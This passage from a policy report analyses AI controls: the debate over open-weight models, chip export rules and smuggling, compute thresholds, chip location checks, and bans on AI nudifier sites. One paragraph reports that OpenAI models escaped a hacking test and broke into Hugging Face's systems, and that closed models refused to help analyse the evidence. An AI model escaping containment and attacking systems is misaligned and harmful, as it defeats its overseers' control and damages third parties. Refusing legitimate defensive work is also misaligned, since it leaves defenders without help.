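Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledged that the tests would need to be global, which means China would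 have to take part.

The two sides disagree most about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. The letter's supporters point to an incident that same month, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. This is a strong example for cybersecurity, where defenders need to examine the same code as attackers, but it has limited relevance to pandemic viruses.

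Anthropic's proposals would also benefit Anthropic, since a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small open-source team can. Mishcon de Reya raises this objection but thinks exempting less capable models is a reasonable answer, as long as AI companies don't set the threshold alone. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but sees no reason to excuse open models from duties that apply to closed ones.

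Chinese models have become common. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers choose among models for each task, so they are probably more willing to switch than most businesses.

A ban on Chinese models in government contracts would be much easier to enforce than a ban on downloading them. Stout lists procurement bans among the government's available tools and notes that such tools target transactions and services rather than the files themselves. Federal contractors are easy to identify and could lose their contracts, so most would probably comply, as most established merchants did with the spam law. The ban could reduce the government's exposure to hidden flaws in foreign models,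 but it would not affect criminals who use the same weights.

The open letter also asks the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and shared datasets. If that produced better American open models, the policy would resemble the music industry's eventual answer to piracy, offering customers something they preferred.

### Safeguards before release

A developer can't change other people's copies of a model, so any safeguard in the weights has to be there before publication, preferably in a form that a few minutes of fine-tuning won't undo. The developer could, for example, leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

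Users with enough computing power could still train the model on what the developer left out, though that should take more data and effort than getting it to stop refusing.

Henderson and Lemley knew of no reliable way to prevent harmful changes to published weights, but researchers are working on ways to make them harder and more expensive. Henderson helped develop an early method. It can raise an attacker's costs considerably, but an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to the weights can always break the safeguards. Amodei also sees promise in recent research on making open-weight models safer, some of it by his own company.

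Compulsory testing of the kind Amodei proposes would require a regulator to judge, before the developer publishes the weights, how well such a safeguard resists attack. If the regulator got it wrong, the developer could fix the next model but not the copies people had already downloaded.

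## Controls on AI chips and computing power

Smugglers can't copy a chip the way people can copy a model's weights, so they must obtain each AI processor they supply to a Chinese company separately. A control that stops nine-tenths of the chips the company wants therefore limits it to the remaining tenth.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating compute on this difference. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, and only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. A few companies also dominate several stages of its production. Data,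 algorithms and trained models have most of these properties to a lesser degree, mainly because people can copy them.

Chips are excludable, but only whoever holds them can exclude users. Once a data centre in Malaysia has its chips, the owner decides who uses them. To keep a user out, the US government has to find out who is using them and then persuade or punish the owner. Detectability is also limited, because satellite images can show a data centre but not who its customers are.

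Sastry and colleagues also accept that compute controls work better on the development of large models than on their use. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much compute.

### Where a lost supplier is hard to replace

Spammers' banks mattered more than their domains because they cost more to replace. Replacement costs also vary along the chip supply chain. Most of the market shares below come from Sastry and colleagues, and the black-market price comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

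| Stage | Main suppliers | Cost of losing the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits (extreme ultraviolet lithography) | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker | Decades of work and billions of dollars, or older machines at a large loss of efficiency |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% of contract production in 2020, and Samsung | Years to build a plant, which needs the same machines |
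| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, with over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors | Moving to another design and adapting the software |
| Finished chips | Many server makers, resellers and brokers | A black-market price of 1.5 to 2 times the normal one |
| Rented computing power | A few giant cloud companies and many small ones | Finding another provider |

Lithography machines and advanced factories are chokepoints. ASML has never sold an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer because the Dutch government has withheld permission, and China cannot buy one elsewhere. Finished chips are a much weaker chokepoint. Nearly all of them come from one designer, but they pass through many hands after leaving the factory, and most smuggling takes place at that stage.

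### Chips designed to fit the rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs US export controls. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and had to define "advanced". Its main measure, which it later named total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

performance score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

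The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, a leading chip of the time, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992.

Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, which did the same arithmetic but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified its next chip, the H100, in the same way and called the result the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that rivalled some leading American ones at the end of 2024.

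A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition and dropped the condition about data exchange, so slower connections no longer exempted a chip. It also added a measure of performance per square millimetre, to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get the same computing power, and extended the controls to many chips that scored 2,400 or more.

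Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 had only about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but unusually fast memory. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, while answering users' questions depends more on how quickly a chip can read from memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at answering questions. Chinese customers probably bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department required a licence for that chip too.

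The chip definition failed in the same way as the robocall law's definition of an autodialer, but it was updated much faster. Congress has left the autodialer definition alone since 1991, while the bureau rewrote its chip definition in about a year. The bureau doesn't need a new statute, and export control law lets it change its rules without advance notice or public comment. An outdated chip definition therefore lets sales escape the controls for a year or two rather than for decades. But that is a long time in AI, and the chips sold in the meantime keep working.

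The latest definition is harder to design around. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, allows some sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 for arithmetic performance and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. It applies only to chips already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to qualify.

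### The export rules in late 2026

That January rule loosened the policy. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200. It now considers each application separately, provided that shipments of a product to China stay below half of what American customers receive, American orders are not delayed, the buyer screens its remote users, and an independent American laboratory has tested the chips. The bureau still presumes that it will refuse licences for more powerful chips, and for any such chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

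*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that the cap would permit 900,000 H200s. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had legally entered mainland China by November. American permission doesn't guarantee sales, because China can restrict imports, as it did with the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again in July 2025.

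On 19 November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules on the countries around China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers renting chips to Chinese companies and formally removes the controls on model weights that the government had stopped enforcing in May 2025.

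The bureau claims authority over foreign products that depend on American technology, including chips made in Taiwan. In principle this gives it much wider jurisdiction than the FCC has over foreign robocallers, but to enforce its rules abroad it needs the cooperation of other governments. It gets no cooperation inside China, where Epoch AI notes that selling a smuggled chip is legal.

### Prosecutions and missing chips

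In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash from a smuggling network. A Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty, and the plea agreement covers 1,776 H100 chips believed to have reached China.

Later cases are much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling. They allege that the company's employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, though they specify only $510 million worth as having arrived. Press reports identify the front company as OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald points out that running the servers in Thailand would have required over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and the country has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's official partners,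 has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, is less clear. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the rest in other warehouses, but did not give a number. Megaspeed denies any smuggling.

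These people and companies have names, addresses and often large assets, so attribution is easier than it was for spam. Prison sentences can also deter people whom a fine would not. But the profits are large too. Suppose a smuggler buys chips at the normal price, sells them for *m* times as much, and loses a share *q* of them to seizure. Ignoring other costs, the business breaks even when

(1 − *q*) × *m* = 1

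If smuggled chips sell for 1.5 times the normal price, enforcers would have to seize a third of them to remove the profit, and half if they sell for twice the price. The $50 million seized from the Hao Global network is 2 percent of what the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted.

### How many chips reached China

Estimates of the total use the H100 as a unit, so that one newer and faster chip counts as several H100-equivalents.

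| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated chip smuggling by extrapolating from known cases. Epoch AI combined two calculations. It started with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, and assumed that investigators had detected around a quarter of all smuggling. That assumption alone would imply a total of 1.1 million, but Epoch AI lowered its central estimate to about 530,000 because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China.

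The other calculation started from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then added an estimate for companies that smuggle chips for their own use, which brought the total to about 700,000 chips.

The assumption about detection matters most, and Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured detection for chips. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 90% of the alleged losses. If Nvidia really has found Megaspeed's chips, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000. But two people told The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, and some of those may not be in Epoch AI's total.

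The three estimates agree, but they are not fully independent because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling, but a sixfold difference for servers is hard to dismiss.

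Despite smuggling on this scale, the controls seem to have reduced China's supply of AI compute considerably, whereas no one has shown a comparable effect for the ban on robocalls. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's, so China has about 9 percent of the world total. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted countries had been providing 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying a fifth of the world's supply, it would have more than twice the compute it has now. However, its share might have fallen even without the controls, because American companies have since increased their spending enormously.

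### The enforcers and the seller

The bureau is small for this task. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted 247 people enforcing export controls on every kind of restricted product, and officers in only nine places abroad. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that staff turnover was nearly 20 percent in 2026 and that the number of licences processed fell by about a quarter. Some former officials told CBS News that the Commerce Department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

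The bureau asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The money would pay for 290 more enforcement agents and increase the number of officers abroad from 25 to 65. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that fines would cover the cost of the agents, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. The FCC's experience suggests that fines are an unreliable source of money, but a server maker or a chip designer can pay far more than a robocaller can.

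Nvidia could do more than any of these officers, since it makes the first sale of nearly all the chips. But its incentives are mixed, like those of the phone carriers that earned money from robocalls. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for and got them anyway. When reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees.

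Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. The admission is strong evidence that smuggling happens, because he testified under oath and against his company's interest, but it does not help estimate the scale.

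In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. This denial does not cover customers whose diversion Nvidia could have discovered. Huang also argued, correctly, that "no company alone can stop smuggling", but Nvidia could still refuse to sell $4.6 billion worth of chips to a company with two people in its office.

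### Renting chips and making them at home

Chinese companies can also use chips abroad without smuggling them. Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them over the internet to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute.

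Ownership can be hard to establish. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as security. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two Nvidia customers in California are Chinese-owned, and a sale within the United States isn't normally an export. The chain of ownership can be obscure even inside China. According to Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which acquired them from a company owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

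In the November 2026 rule, the bureau changed the definition so that it covers use as well as location. Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance in total. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Data centres that share their work count as one. Those already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". In May the bureau told legitimate data centre operators that they did not have to stop, so some will have to undo arrangements that it tolerated six months earlier. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about those arrangements are open to dispute.

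Losing access to Nvidia's chips is a more serious threat than removal from the FCC's robocall database, which a new company can join for $100. A data centre continually needs new chips, and no other company sells an equally good substitute. An operator could start again under another name only if Nvidia or a server maker sold billions of dollars' worth of chips to another unknown firm.

China also makes its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Figures from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk together imply a total of very roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about as much computing power as smuggled chips provided. SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, has to use older lithography machines, which makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce. Some Huawei chips did not come from SMIC. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company, after investigators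 found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor.

The government responded by making chip factories check their customers. A factory must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is approved or the factory can show that the chip isn't restricted. The November rule leaves the factory fewer ways to show this. Only a handful of factories make advanced chips, so this is easier to enforce than a rule covering thousands of resellers.

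Export controls probably do encourage China to develop its own chip industry, as critics often object, but China wanted one anyway, and the controls on lithography machines make it harder to build. Controls on finished chips are more doubtful because they guarantee business for Huawei from customers who might otherwise prefer Nvidia. If Huawei's output grows enough, Nvidia's chips will no longer be a chokepoint.

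### Thresholds for training

Some laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers must meet extra safety duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10^26, as did the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

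An H100 in a well-run data centre performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To reach 10^26 in 90 days, a developer would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

Training a model with enough computing power to reach the American threshold would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. The threshold therefore leaves out universities and most startups, and a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do. The European threshold is set at a tenth as much computing power.

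But the connection between training compute and ability keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes fewer than 10^25 after 27 months. DeepSeek's V3 shows how far a developer can get below the limit. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each word fragment (token) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about

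6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

Developers can also stay below a threshold deliberately. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four methods that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an already trained model, and applying more compute when people use the model. Distillation similarly lets a developer benefit from training that a competitor paid for.

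Extra compute at the time of use is the hardest of these to deal with, because it adds nothing to the training total. A model may answer a question many times and choose the best answer, or reason at length before replying. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), mostly from Google DeepMind, give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. As a hypothetical example, Ansari suggests that a developer might replace 10^26 operations of training with 10^24 and a lot of computation afterwards. Goemans and colleagues stress that this substitution works only within limits. Still, none of the thresholds that Ansari compares counts computation at the time of use.

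As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, so the law covers models that nobody worries about. It also misses efficient models that it ought to cover. The European Commission can change the number without new legislation, and can extend the rules to a dangerous model that falls below it. This is better than writing a number permanently into a statute, provided the Commission uses these powers. Ansari thinks thresholds are still useful as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing.

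Using more computation when a model runs weakens thresholds based on training compute, but it does not weaken controls on chips. A company that lets its model reason for longer needs more chips to serve the same number of customers, which is one reason the H20 chip was so useful to Chinese firms.

### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed depended on people visiting warehouses and counting chips. Several proposals would have the chips report their location instead. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require this capability in advanced chips before export.

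One method measures how quickly a chip answers. A trusted server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km away

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore faster than a signal could travel to Hong Kong and back, a distance of about 2,600 kilometres each way, the chip can't be in Hong Kong. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key. The method cannot distinguish between nearby places on opposite sides of a border, and a chip that stops replying may have broken down or lost its connection rather than been smuggled.

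Nvidia has developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators helps detect smuggling. A system like this catches smugglers only if they can't decline to use it or switch it off. Location checks also do nothing about chips already in circulation that lack them, or about rented chips, which are where their owners say they are.

Customers may object to location tracking more strongly than smugglers do, because a chip that reports its position to the United States could also reveal where a company keeps its computers and how many it has. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. If buyers in other countries come to distrust American chips, some will choose Huawei's.

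Sastry and colleagues discuss more ambitious measures, such as an international register of chips, limits on how many chips can be connected together, and chips that block large training runs unless several parties approve. Some of these still need fundamental research. They could also expose trade secrets or concentrate power in whoever holds the controls, so Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing.

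### Checking who rents it

Cloud companies already know who pays them. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to make companies that sell computing power for advanced AI development identify their customers as banks do. The January 2026 rule applies this idea to H200s sold to China by requiring the buyers to screen remote users. In practice, the November rule also forces data centres elsewhere to identify their customers, because they can't stay under the limit without knowing who owns those customers.

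The checks are feasible for large training runs. If a Chinese developer needed 32,000 H100s but could rent at most 760 in any one data centre, it would have to use more than 40 unconnected sites, and training one model across them would be extremely awkward. The developer could hide behind a front company, as the alleged smugglers did, but a single customer renting thousands of chips for months is hard to overlook.

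Someone who only wants to run a finished model can rent a few dozen chips, or send requests to a service that runs the model for them. Providers handle huge numbers of these requests, many generated by software, and a false name is much easier to maintain for a small account. To find misuse, a provider would have to look at what people ask as well as who they are, which intrudes much more on their privacy than recording who rented a data centre. Ansari found that working commercial technology already existed for 15 of 20 possible methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting model use, but none was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. People who run open-weight models on their own machines don't use a provider at all.

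## Bans on harmful uses of AI

Bans on misuse are the AI controls most like the bans on spam, robocalls and piracy, because both forbid acts that huge numbers of people can commit cheaply.

Sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-made nude or sexual images of real people, are the best-documented case. Anyone with a photograph of someone can make one on a "nudifier", a website or app that turns the photograph into a nude image or sex video. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 such sites in March 2026, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The first few images are usually free, and some services charge as little as a dollar for another.

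### Laws on images and laws on tools

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this duty, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain about a platform that ignores them.

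The Act does not forbid making the image or supplying the tool. Two weeks after it passed, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video*, ten nudifiers still had a foothold on mainstream platforms. (Indicator is a publication that investigates online deception.)

Britain has gone further. Since February 2026 it has been a crime there to create such an image of an adult, or to ask someone else to make one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, also makes it a crime to supply a nudification tool.

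The European Union amended its AI Act to ban providers from offering systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. As Köver explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026), it includes general chatbots and image generators unless they have adequate safeguards against such images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

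The European definition describes the picture rather than the software, so it should still apply as the software changes, just as the words "artificial voice" let the FCC apply a 1991 law to AI-voiced robocalls. Its weak point is consent, because a provider can't tell from a photograph whether the person in it has agreed. In practice, the ban therefore depends on what regulators accept as an adequate safeguard.

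Minnesota's new ban on nudifiers may cover too much. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block it in July 2026. Techdirt, a technology blog with no sympathy for xAI or for nudifiers, called the law ridiculously overbroad and pretty clearly unconstitutional. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and it applies even if the person in the image didn't object. A judge ruled against xAI in September. According to Techdirt, which criticized the ruling, the judge reasoned that a company that waits almost three months to sue can't claim irreparable harm. That reasoning doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

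### The first day of the European ban

Mantzarlis found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) that nine of the ten most visited nudifiers were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. Their main step towards complying with the law was a checkbox or pop-up where users confirm that they have consent.

The investigators tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of someone who doesn't exist, to avoid undressing a real person. No site rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test shows that the sites don't block nudity in general, but it can't show that they broke the law, because no real person was involved. Regulators will have the same difficulty. Mantzarlis suggests they will need either full access to how the sites process photographs or legal permission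 to test the sites with pictures that volunteers donate.

*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth site, whose terms specify Estonian law, appeared to be down. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, complained that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras".

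One day is too short a time to judge any law. National regulators do most of the enforcement, and some have barely started. Ireland's AI Office, which is responsible for many of the largest technology companies, was five months old. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

More time won't solve every problem with enforcement. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide, so even perfect enforcement in the EU would affect only about a sixth of their traffic. The fines will also deter Google or xAI far more than they deter the operators of these sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could identify only 14 companies behind the sites in its sample, and found none with a single registration in a country that makes ownership transparent. One of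 the busiest sites has registrations in England and Belize, puts its contracts under Estonian law, and uses one company to collect the money and another to provide the service. A regulator could easily impose a record fine that nobody pays, as the FCC has with robocallers.

### Lawsuits and seizures

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifiers in August 2024 and later extended the case to 22. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports the results after 18 months. Chiu's office had managed to serve legal papers on eight defendants. Two had settled, and the city expected to win by default against at least three others because they had not answered the suit. Eleven sites had shut down, "at least in California".

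Most spam lawsuits achieved less than this, but a site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else, and a default judgment against a foreign company may be impossible to collect.

Suing is even harder for victims than for the city. Chiu says it is almost impossible to work out which site made a particular image, so a victim usually doesn't know which one to sue. Attribution fails at a different step than it does with spam, because a victim may learn who shared the picture and still not know whose software made it.

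Prosecutors have had more visible success against sites that publish deepfakes. The Justice Department seized several domains in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 sites with sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). MrDeepFakes, once the best-known of these sites, closed in 2025 after a service provider cut it off and it lost data.

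A video library is hard to rebuild after a site is shut down, as the closure of Megaupload showed for films. A nudifier doesn't need a library because its customers supply the photographs, so its operator can run the same software at a new web address.

Traces of a domain can remain online after authorities seize it. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or otherwise associated with it. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on domains that were already gone. They want search engines to drop a whole domain automatically once authorities seize it.

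### App stores, hosts and payment companies

Nudifiers depend on other companies at least as much as spammers did. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 104 of the 181 sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample. Another 28 used the hosting company Vercel, and 65 had bought their domain names from Namecheap. Indicator's earlier study, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, found in July 2025 that 53 of 85 nudifiers let visitors sign in with a Google account. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue stresses that it has no evidence the infrastructure companies know what these customers do.

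If Cloudflare or Namecheap refused this business, many sites would go down at once. How long they stayed down would depend on how hard they were to replace. The sites use standard software that an operator can quickly install elsewhere, and many already have spares. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 busy sites more closely, it found at least 12 groups of domains that each appeared to have a single operator. One round of removals would probably achieve no more than suspending a spammer's domains did.

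App stores are a stronger chokepoint, especially on iPhones, where most people have no other convenient way to install software. In January 2026 a watchdog group, the Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times. The stores deleted most of them, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many in March using the usual search terms. The same searches returned none in June.

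That is one of the clearest changes anyone has measured, but it covers only what people find when they search for words like "undress". An app that calls itself a photo editor or face-swapper can do the same thing without using those words. Advertisers have already changed their wording in a similar way. Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* describes Facebook advertisements that promised "spicy" or "naughty" videos and led to innocent-looking domains, some of which showed automated checkers a harmless page and human visitors the real one. Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps* reports that Meta had by then sued a company behind a network of nudifiers and removed thousands of advertisements.

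Removing advertisements may not greatly reduce visits to the established nudifier sites. Display advertising brought in 2.7 percent of the 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026, and social media brought in 3.6 percent. More than half came from people who went straight to the site, and a quarter from unpaid search results. Some of those direct visitors may have first seen an advertisement, so the figures may understate advertising's importance, but search engines look like a more promising target. On 2 December the European Commission asked Google Search, the two app stores and Meta what they were doing to keep people away from nudifiers.

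Payment methods have changed more than anything else since the campaign against counterfeit software. Pharmacy spammers who lost card processing could not persuade ordinary Americans to pay in Bitcoin. Some nudifier sites get around this with an intermediary that takes the customer's card payment and passes it on as cryptocurrency. The customer sees a familiar checkout page, and the card network has more trouble telling what the money is for. Other sites accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app's currency, which people buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One site with over a million visitors a month recruits "dealers" to collect payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo, and advertises that dealers can earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

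Test purchases could still expose these arrangements. An investigator can find out which intermediary took the money by buying credits, without uploading anyone's photograph. Brand owners kept complaining because they were losing sales, but no company has a comparable financial interest in protecting the women in these pictures. A public agency would therefore have to investigate, or the law would have to require payment companies to do it.

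The business can probably afford some disruption. One large nudifier says it has paid its affiliates, the people who send it customers, $2.6 million in commissions at rates of up to 40 percent. If so, those customers spent at least

$2,600,000 ÷ 0.40 = $6.5 million

Patane could not verify the claim, and a site trying to recruit affiliates has every reason to exaggerate.

### Has traffic fallen?

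Published traffic figures do not yet answer the question. The October 2025 figure comes from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*.

| Period | Sites counted | Visits per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites that Indicator tracks | More than 10 million |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample | About 54 million |
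| October 2026 | Ten most visited nudifiers, according to Mantzarlis | More than 38 million |

The table doesn't reliably show how traffic changed, because the rows cover different lists of sites. Comparing the first and last rows suggests that traffic nearly quadrupled in a year, while comparing the last two suggests that it fell by about 30 percent. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also counted image editors and face-swappers that lack safeguards, and these attract people with other purposes.

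Indicator's comparison over time is more reliable. Visits to its ten sites rose by 4 percent in the six months to October 2025, and visits to Clothoff, one of the most notorious, more than doubled. The Take It Down Act became law during that period, but it doesn't cover the tools, so the increase in visits is weak evidence about bans that do.

### What the provider of a hosted model can do

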